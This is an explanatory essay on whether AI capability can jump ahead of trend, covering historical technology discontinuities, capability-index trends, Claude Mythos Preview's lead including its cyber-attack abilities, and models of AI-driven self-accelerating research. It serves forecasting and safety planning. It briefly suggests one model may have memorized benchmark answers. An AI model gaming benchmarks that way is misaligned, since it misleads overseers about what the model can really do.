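AI Impacts studied 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years ahead of trend. Most were in trends so irregular that a departure from the trend meant little.

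| | All jumps over 10 years | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

On average, each trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years. These jumps made up 1.4% of new records and 14% of all progress. Ten events caused them, which is fewer than the number of jumps because one event can break several records.

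| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | size of ship | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
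| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The size of a jump on some measure is a poor guide to how much an invention mattered. Some of these inventions were of little use to the people who paid for them. As Grace describes, the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it apparently never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun could shell Paris from 75 miles away, but it fired small payloads and was only accurate enough to hit a city. Penicillin, on the other hand, did not put the decline in US syphilis deaths even ten years ahead of its trend.

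### From other technologies to AI

AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in a third of the trends it studied, but it chose trends in which it suspected a jump, so that share is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. The researchers may also have missed some jumps, because they covered certain trends for only part of their history. The selected trends are an imperfect comparison for AI, even though many people suspect a jump there too, because the study's examples came largely from inventions already famous as leaps, while the suspected jump in AI hasn't happened yet.

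The results also depend on the curve used as the trend. The size of the Royal Navy's largest ships jumped up to eleven times relative to an exponential or linear trend, depending on the measure of size, but never relative to a hyperbola, a curve whose percentage growth rate keeps rising. The *Great Eastern* was 11 or 13 years ahead of that hyperbola, instead of 400. A forecaster who expects AI to progress at a constant growth rate may therefore mistake steady acceleration for a series of jumps.

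Some jumps were gradual on a different measure. The first aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Grace notes that if it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But aeroplanes first had to reach a range of 1,600 miles, and their speed grew along with their range. The first to cross without stopping was about four times as fast as a liner. The missile of 1957 was similar, because a ballistic missile must fly at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Grace thinks that someone who had watched rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could have predicted the jump.

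In AI, forecasters may get similar warning from measures that change smoothly, such as a model's loss, but only if they know which measure to watch and where the threshold is.

AI Impacts has found no convincing argument that large jumps are more likely in AI than in other technologies, though it considers the question open. It has little evidence from AI. Apart from chess, it examined AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. It found no jump of more than ten years' progress, but it had only two years of earlier contest results to extrapolate from. It did not investigate a claim that the game-playing system AlphaZero was a discontinuity. All of this work predates the rapid improvement of language models.

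### A steeper slope since 2024

Several historical jumps marked the start of faster growth. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before. In 1956, the British Fairey Delta 2 jet put the airspeed record 19 years ahead of its trend, and the record then rose by 129 miles per hour a year, compared with 16 before. Language models began to improve faster in late 2024, but without much of a jump at the start.

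The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model on one scale, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 onwards. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14.

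The table compares the first line, extended past its end in February 2025, with the second, which Epoch AI itself extrapolates beyond June 2026.

| Date | Old trend | New trend | Gap | Time to close the gap at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 | 4.7 | 9 months |
| September 2025 | 139.0 | 151.5 | 12.5 | 2 years |
| September 2026 | 145.4 | 165.7 | 20.3 | 3.2 years |

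Only the nine-month gap in September 2024 could qualify as a discontinuity. It is small by AI Impacts' standards, and the 90% ranges around the two lines overlap. The rest of the gap opened gradually over the following two years. None of the 13 record-setting reasoning models was more than 1.6 points, or about six weeks of progress, above the new line. Epoch AI fitted that line to the same 13 models, which makes progress look slightly smoother than it was.

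A forecaster who extrapolated the old trend in September 2024 would have been off by more than three years by September 2026, but she would have had many chances to correct her forecast. For example, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147, while the old trend predicted about 136.

The new line has predicted well so far. It gives a score of 165.3, with a 90% range from 162 to 171, for 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives the model's score as 167.

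The timing suggests that reasoning caused the faster growth, but doesn't prove it. For simplicity, Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the second line also reflects better data, larger training runs and anything else that changed after early 2025.

### How far ahead was Claude Mythos Preview?

Claude Mythos Preview is the strongest recent candidate for a jump in AI. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but released it only to selected partners, largely because of its ability to attack software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes "a striking leap" in the model's benchmark scores and measures it with Anthropic's own version of the ECI. That version uses about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

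Anthropic split its trend at each of three recent models in turn and found that the later part was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier part. The highest ratio comes from splitting the trend at Claude Opus 4.6, the model just before Mythos Preview, so the later slope depends on two models released two months apart. One unusually strong model makes any short stretch look steep, so the ratio could reflect either a one-time jump or a lasting change of pace.

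The distance above the old line is more informative, and Anthropic reported it in the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7. A line through its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is about 5.8 points above that line. That is about five months of progress at the old rate (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years). AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity is more than 20 times as long.

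This comparison includes only Anthropic's models. *How good is Mythos?*, a May 2026 analysis in the newsletter Point Estimate, compared Mythos Preview with models from all companies. Using Epoch AI's published code and the benchmark results in the system card, it estimated an ECI of 160.35, about one month ahead of the industry's trend. The lead rose to two months when the newsletter replaced a flawed coding benchmark with a better one and added a few benchmarks that Epoch AI leaves out. Even that may be too high, because the analysis dates Mythos Preview from its announcement and other models from their general release. Sixteen days after the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which Epoch AI gives an ECI of 161.7.

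Estimates for cybersecurity differ more. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a separate index and found that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. Point Estimate pooled a smaller set of tests and found that it was less than a month ahead.

| Estimate | Compared with | Months ahead | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
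| Anthropic, general | its own earlier models | 5 | not given |
| Point Estimate, from Anthropic's chart | Anthropic's earlier models | 5–7 | not given |
| Point Estimate, Epoch AI's benchmarks | all companies | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| Point Estimate, revised benchmarks | all companies | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| Epoch AI, cyber | all companies | 7 | 3 to 13 |
| Point Estimate, cyber | all companies | 0.75 | 2.6 at the 90th percentile |

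According to Epoch AI, some early tests used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and others were too easy to separate the two models. For example, on CyberGym, which asks a model to trigger known software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Point Estimate considers this the strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI suspects that both scores are close to the highest achievable, partly because some of the test's descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw. Mythos Preview was clearly better on later, harder tests, so Epoch AI's estimate is more convincing, although its range is wide. By the same measure, GPT-5.5 was three months ahead of the trend.

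The seven months apply mainly to writing exploits, which are working attacks on known flaws. The evidence about finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage to search for them, and older models might have found many of them with the same budget. In curl, a software library that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

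### Why was it ahead?

The most likely explanation is that Anthropic trained a larger model. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi argues that the company learned to make good use of a model bigger than its Opus series, and that this gain came on top of ordinary progress. Anthropic has not published the model's size, but according to Zvi its tokens cost five times as much as those of Opus 4.6.

Claude Opus 4.7 supports this explanation. Anthropic released it nine days after announcing Mythos Preview and acknowledged that it was the weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). It was only 1.0 point above the old trend, which puts it about one month ahead and is within the margin of error. The second post, Zvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, treats this as further evidence that the extra size put Mythos Preview ahead. If all of Anthropic's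 research had suddenly become faster, its smaller models should eventually have moved above the trend too, though Opus 4.7 may have come too early to show this.

A training run two to five times as large as the trend predicted would have been enough to get five months ahead. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so it roughly doubles in five months. If software also improves tenfold a year, effective compute grows roughly fivefold in five months. Removing an obstacle to parallel training could cause a jump of this kind, but Anthropic has not disclosed what had previously kept it from training a model like this.

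Faster research is a more worrying explanation, because it could make later models improve faster too. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. It calls this its most direct evidence, but also the part it can least support in public, because the details are confidential. It did not know whether the faster rise would continue.

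Later models show little sign of a lasting change in the trend. Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8, from May, did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5, from June, was on the expected trend in AI research ability and scored only modestly higher than Mythos Preview in cyber. Two months is a short period, but a lasting change as large as the highest slope ratio should have begun to show.

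The estimated size of the jump depends on the choice of benchmarks, which Anthropic calls its greatest uncertainty. Most of Anthropic's tests are too easy for Mythos Preview, so a few difficult ones largely determine the score, and another reasonable selection could make the lead larger or smaller. When Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models to check how stable the slope ratio was, the rise remained, but its size varied considerably.

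Zvi reports that the technology writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale and found that Claude models had gone from well behind OpenAI's to slightly ahead, with no acceleration in the industry as a whole. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the conversion was meaningful. Zvi thinks it probably was, but prefers to compare Claude models with each other, because whatever lowered the scores of earlier Claude models should have lowered this one's too. That is a good reason to believe Anthropic made a jump. For someone preparing for the most capable AI from any company, the industry-wide figure of one or two months is more relevant.

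### Single tests and averages

Scores on individual benchmarks can rise far more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April). The later scores in the table are from the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

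| Model | Released | ARC-AGI-3 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.5% | 155.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | 161.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 167 |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The foundation treats this figure as the like-for-like result. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with another harness that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing long contexts. Plotting that score on the same curve as the earlier ones would make a change of harness look like progress.

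Opus 5 scored about 60 times as high as Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, but only 6.6 points higher on the ECI. The ECI frontier normally rises that much in five and a half months, which is the time between the two models' releases.

Zvi quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's explanation of how steady progress can produce a sudden jump in a benchmark score. Suppose that an AI starts with an IQ of 100 and gains one point a year, and that every task in a benchmark requires an IQ of 120. The AI's score stays at zero for 20 years and then jumps to 100%. Real benchmarks contain tasks of varying difficulty, so their scores rise less abruptly, but an AI can still go from failing almost every task to passing most of them within a few months if the tasks are similar.

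AI Impacts' method cannot meaningfully measure the size of the rise on ARC-AGI-3, because there was almost no earlier progress to extrapolate. AI Impacts treats measures that start at zero separately, since any first success on them would count as infinitely many years of progress.

Passing a test for the first time can also look like a bigger advance than it is. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack, designed by the UK's AI Security Institute, on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But Point Estimate notes that Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt.

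A flawed test can make progress appear to jump. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, about ten months ahead of the trend. OpenAI had found serious faults in at least 16.4% of the problems, such as tests that reject correct solutions, so a fair score should not exceed 83.6%. To reach 93.9%, the model must have passed more than half of the faulty problems, and Point Estimate suspects that it had memorized some of the answers.

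An average over many benchmarks is therefore a better guide to general progress, but it can hide the abilities that make a model dangerous. Zvi replies to Alexander that sometimes the tasks above a threshold are the ones that matter. For example, an attacker who completes 28 of the 32 steps needed to take over a network has not taken it over, even if the average number of completed steps is rising smoothly.

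### Is a year the right unit?

A lead of five months seems trivial compared with the telegraph's 2,085 years, partly because AI improves so quickly. At 14 points a year, even a moderate discontinuity of ten years would require one model to raise the ECI frontier by 140 points. The weakest 2023 model and the strongest 2026 model in Epoch AI's table are only 108 points apart, so a new model could score far above everything in the table and still be less than ten years ahead of the trend.

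The same gain also equals fewer months of progress when the trend is steeper. An increase of 7 points equals about six months of progress at the present rate, but about 13 months at the rate before reasoning models. If a field keeps accelerating, jumps of the same number of points will look smaller when measured in months.

Base rates have a similar problem. AI Impacts found about one large, robust jump per trend every thousand years. That implies about a 0.2% chance of such a jump in the 21 months between the first reasoning model and Claude Fable 5, the latest record-setter in Epoch AI's table. But 1.4% of new records in the study were such jumps, and 13 reasoning models set a record in those months, which implies a chance of about 17%. Neither figure is a reliable forecast, since the study deliberately chose trends likely to contain jumps. The two differ almost a hundredfold because AI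 models set a new record every couple of months, while some of the historical trends could go centuries without one.

Years are still a useful unit for someone who has to prepare, because if later models build on the gain, a five-month jump makes every later level of capability arrive five months earlier than expected. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a level 28 points above the present frontier. At today's rate, that level is two years away, so a five-month jump would remove about a fifth of the time left.

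A steeper slope can remove more warning. At the rate before reasoning models, those 28 points would have taken about four years and five months. At the faster rate they take two years, so a forecaster who had relied on the old trend would lose about two years and five months of warning, even though AI Impacts would not count any single model as a discontinuity.

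## Could faster training set off self-accelerating AI research?

AI speeding up AI research is the most discussed way that the capability curve could keep getting steeper. OpenAI made a related point in its 2018 post, noting that faster training would let researchers try out ideas more quickly.

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and ten experiments to run. Each experiment takes ten days and can use only 1,000 chips efficiently, so the company runs all ten at once. If better parallelism lets each experiment use all 10,000 chips efficiently, each takes one day, and the company can run them one after another. Either way, it gets ten results in ten days from the same amount of computation. But when the experiments run one after another, researchers can use each result to design the next experiment, provided they can analyse it overnight.

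Faster training speeds up research but does not make it self-accelerating. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the two effects in a simple mathematical model. Higher research productivity speeds up progress, but improvements amplify each other only if each one helps the next more than the growing difficulty of research hinders it.

### The feedback loop and its condition

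*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. These systems would improve AI software, and better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which would improve the software further. Eth and Davidson use the term "software intelligence explosion" for the case where progress keeps getting faster.

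Eth and Davidson expect an initial burst of progress in any case. A company with enough chips to train a frontier model can probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards. Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and they guess that this many copies working as researchers could cut that to a month or two. Progress after that depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find.

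In their toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the pattern continues, each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. All the doublings together would then take eight months, since 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8, although physical limits would slow progress at some point.

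Research gets harder in both cases. Progress accelerates only if each doubling of software efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the last. Eth and Davidson write this condition as r > 1, where r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. The table applies this to a case in which the first doubling takes a month.

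| r | Research per doubling, relative to the last | Time per doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4× | 2× | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 2.7× | 1.35× | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 2× | 1× | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 1.6× | 0.82× | 4.8 months |
| 2 | 1.4× | 0.71× | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 1.3× | 0.63× | 2.7 months |

If r is close to the threshold, it matters little in practice whether it is above or below. A thousandfold improvement takes about 14.5 months if r is 0.9 and 7.7 months if r is 1.1, and anyone preparing for dangerous systems would be short of time in either case.

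Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research effort has grown. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a certain class of logic problems. Eth and Davidson put r at about 1 to 4 for AI software, partly because these studies miss improvements that make a model more capable rather than cheaper.

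But computing power was growing throughout the period that these studies cover, so some of the gains may be due to hardware. Eth and Davidson therefore lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware. In the table, the two ends of that range correspond to 85 years and a little over three months. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion under these conditions at 30% to 60%.

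### Training time as a bottleneck

The toy model assumes that AI researchers can use every improvement immediately. In reality, many improvements take effect only after developers have trained a new model, which can take months. If the first generation takes four months to train and each later one takes half as long, then all generations together take

4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + ... = 8 months

however many there are. More generally, if the first run takes time T and each run takes k times as long as the last, with k below 1, the total is T / (1 − k). For a first run of two months, Eth and Davidson get a total of eight months if each run is a quarter shorter than the last, and 20 months if each is a tenth shorter. If every run stays at four months, there are only three generations a year. Progress could then accelerate only if each generation were a bigger improvement than the one before.

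Shorter training runs use up some of the efficiency gains that developers could otherwise put into better models. If a new method makes training 30 times as efficient, a developer can put the whole gain into a model with 30 times the effective compute, but the run will take just as long. In Eth and Davidson's example, the developer instead uses a factor of three to shorten the run from two months to 20 days, which leaves a factor of ten for a better model.

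The next table compares the two choices for a company whose software becomes four times as efficient with every generation. One puts the whole gain into larger models, and the other uses a factor of two of it to shorten the next run.

| Generation | Larger models: finished in month | Effective compute | Shorter runs: finished in month | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1× | 4 | 1× |
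| 2 | 8 | 4× | 6 | 2× |
| 3 | 12 | 16× | 7 | 4× |
| 4 | 16 | 64× | 7.5 | 8× |
| 5 | 20 | 256× | 7.75 | 16× |

With shorter runs, the company reaches 16 times the original effective compute in less than eight months instead of 12, though it needs two more generations. But its researchers have to find successive fourfold gains in two months, then one month, then two weeks. If they need four months each time, the company has given up half of every gain without progressing any faster. An explosion therefore requires both that r stays above 1 and that runs keep getting shorter, and Eth and Davidson acknowledge that shortening the runs might make it impossible to keep r above 1. They think training time would more likely delay an explosion than prevent it. Using a separate model, Davidson estimates that training time would make the passage from fully automated research to superhuman AI up to three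 times as long.

So far, companies seem to have preferred better models to shorter training runs. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei as writing that gains in cost efficiency "end up entirely devoted to training smarter models". Eth and Davidson expect this to change if progress becomes very fast, because a model that took months to train would soon be out of date. Developers could also skip long runs and improve prompts, tools or short post-training instead. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI got 18 months of progress out of a single base model, developers can make a lot of progress this way.

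Training runs also have a minimum length, set by the sequential optimization steps and, in reinforcement learning, by the length of the tasks. Developers also need time to test a model before they trust it with the next round of research. Suppose the minimum is two weeks. The runs in the example then take four months, two months, one month and two weeks, and every later run takes two weeks. That allows about 26 generations a year, which is extremely fast, but progress no longer accelerates because of shorter runs.

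Better parallel training contributes to the loop mainly by lowering this floor. It also lets a company with enough chips shorten its runs without losing effective compute. But AI researchers could not keep repeating the gain, since utilization cannot exceed 100%. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI that is good at only some parts of AI research to cause a growth spurt. They expect the spurt to stall when those parts reach such a ceiling or the other parts become the bottleneck.

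### More researchers, same number of chips

Experiments need chips, so a company that suddenly had a million AI researchers might find most of them waiting for computing time. How much this would slow them down depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort as

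F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is the compute available for research, L is the amount of intellectual work by people or AI, and γ sets the relative weight of the two. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for missing chips. If it is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling, however many researchers there are. The table shows what happens if L grows 1,000-fold while K stays the same, with equal weights.

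| σ | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330× |
| 1 | 32× |
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 0 | none |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This suggests they could replace one with the other, and gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

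In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of experiments that a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. These models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, even though computation got cheaper. Here σ is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments grows too.

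The two versions differ on whether software progress can relieve the shortage of chips. Eth and Davidson argue that it can, because better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run an experiment of that size. Whitfill and Wu reply, in effect, that the same algorithms also advance the frontier, so a company can run no more experiments near the frontier than before.

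Researchers might not need experiments near the frontier. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But in Whitfill and Wu's second version, a fixed ability to extrapolate from small experiments gives only a one-time increase in the number of useful experiments. To escape the limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

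Josephson is more sceptical about small experiments. His team tested three improvements that work at any scale, which together made training a small model about 3.5 times as efficient. He estimates the transformer's scale-dependent advantage at 10- to 50-fold. He does cite DeepSeek as an example of progress with scarce chips. It trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 31 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1 405B. But the methods that helped DeepSeek most also work best at large scale.

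Neither of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is strong evidence. They had only 27 data points and no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. They took the ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. But Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. The first estimate is also sensitive to how Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices. When they used a different method, σ fell to 0.89, just below the threshold.

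Historical data are little help to anyone in predicting what happens when growth in chips stops, because chips, researchers and algorithms all grew together in the past. Growth in chips probably would not stop completely, because better AI brings in money for more hardware. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic loop. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity, meaning unlimited growth in finite time, within six years.

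### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to estimate σ by asking how much research effort increases when AI gains one point on the ECI. Their condition for an acceleration that sustains itself has three factors:

return to research × growth in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

They use 1 for the first factor, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the last, the number of ECI points a model gains when efficiency grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The middle factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, which means each ECI point must increase research effort by more than about 15%.

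Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI for engineers was still doubtful. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would take a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

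Small changes in the assumptions can reverse this conclusion. The 9% is an average. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19%. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as the Epoch AI essay estimated, while research inputs only triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

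The newest estimate is also close to the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per chip. If AI can do only half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research effort about sixfold at most, because people still have to do the rest. If AI learns to do more tasks but does no more work per chip, the same chips have to be divided among more tasks.

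An explosion requires two versions of r to exceed 1, one for the range of tasks and one for the work done per chip. Tadepalli estimates the first at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the second at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations overall, but in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, so the 49% is probably too high if either is a serious bottleneck.

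### What the companies report

AI companies have begun to publish measures of how far they have automated their own research. The figures below are all self-reported. The first comes from *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about Anthropic's data, and the fourth comes from a post Anthropic published in September 2026 on measuring the pace of AI development. Cunningham and colleagues cite the others.

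| Company | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of its code that Claude writes | under 5% before Claude Code | 80% in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | about 8× by mid-2026 |
| Anthropic | Research decisions on which Claude beat people | 50% for 2025 models | 64% in April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research work that Claude leads | under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |
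| OpenAI | Share of research compute used to run coding models | level in early 2026 | 100× by July 2026 |

These numbers mostly measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research advances. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads, and lines of code are a poor measure of scientific progress. The company reports that it has not seen a sustained doubling of its overall pace. The frontier on the ECI has risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024, which is consistent with that report.

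One reason may be that AI quickly runs out of easy improvements. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are only weak evidence about larger research projects.

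*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* notes that improvements can start to amplify each other before any acceleration is visible, so a steady pace does not prove that the loop is still too weak to accelerate progress. For example, if r is 1.07, Tadepalli's central estimate, and software efficiency doubles in six months, the next doubling would take only about eight days less. No current benchmark is precise enough to detect that difference.

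## When should safety research begin if a sudden rise is possible?

Nobody can tell from today's pace of progress whether AI research is about to accelerate, so nobody can say how long safety researchers have. They have two reasons to start before the danger is close. First, some research may take longer than the time left because each step has to wait for the one before, even if capability rises smoothly and everyone sees it coming. Second, capability could jump before researchers do the work they had planned, leaving too little time even for a project that needs only a few months.

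If AI capability rises smoothly, funders can work back from the trend to decide when safety research should begin, but to prepare for a sudden rise, they have to decide how much to spend on something that may never happen.

### Research that more people cannot speed up

Serial research time is the calendar time a research programme needs, however many people work on it, because some steps depend on earlier ones. *A note about differential technological development*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates it with a toy model in which making general AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people work on at the same time. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces, which extra staff cannot shorten.

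Ten researchers would need 100 years for the whole programme. Forty could finish it in 25 years, with four working on the long pieces and 36 on the rest, but 4,000 would still need 25 years. If general AI is 26 years away, anything that brings its arrival forward by two years leaves the work unfinished, even if it also completes all 900 researcher-years of parallel work.

The 25-year figure is invented, and the argument depends on whether real safety research requires a similarly long stretch of work that must be done in sequence. According to the post, many people can fairly easily share the work of observing how present systems behave, but finding the right concepts may have to wait for a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished theory. A commenter objects that the post's examples come from mathematics and theory, where work is unusually sequential, and that engineering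 speeds up greatly when a country assigns many people to it, as in wartime. The reply is that safety research isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to solve the safety problem even in principle.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2014), in an essay for the Global Priorities Project, expected much shorter delays. He listed serial depth among the reasons to start early but was least certain of that one, and the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most. The two views differ more than tenfold, and neither is based on measurements of safety research.

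Using AI systems as researchers would not remove the problem. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No matter how many engineers join the team, they will not manage it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. AI research also has sequential steps, and a million AI researchers would have to avoid duplicating each other's work. Trammell expects a large but limited one-time gain from AI researchers sharing code and context instantly.

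These constraints slow capability research as well as safety research. If AI labour became almost free, each field could advance only as fast as its sequential steps allowed, and safety would fall behind if its chain of steps were longer. Better parallel training could shorten training runs in both fields, but it wouldn't speed up steps where someone has to work out what to measure.

### The break-even chance of an early jump

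Suppose a funder can pay for safety research now or in five years. Research done now cuts the risk by 60%, no matter when the rise in capability comes. Research done in five years cuts it by 70%, because researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones, but it achieves nothing if capability jumps before then. If the chance of an early jump is p, the later research cuts the risk by 70% × (1 − p) on average. This equals 60% when p is about 14%, so funding research now is better if an early jump is more likely than that.

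More generally, early work wins when

p > 1 − (benefit of early work / benefit of later work)

| Early work cuts risk by | Later work cuts risk by | Early work wins if the chance of an early jump exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 70% | 7% |
| 60% | 70% | 14% |
| 60% | 90% | 33% |
| 35% | 70% | 50% |
| 7% | 70% | 90% |

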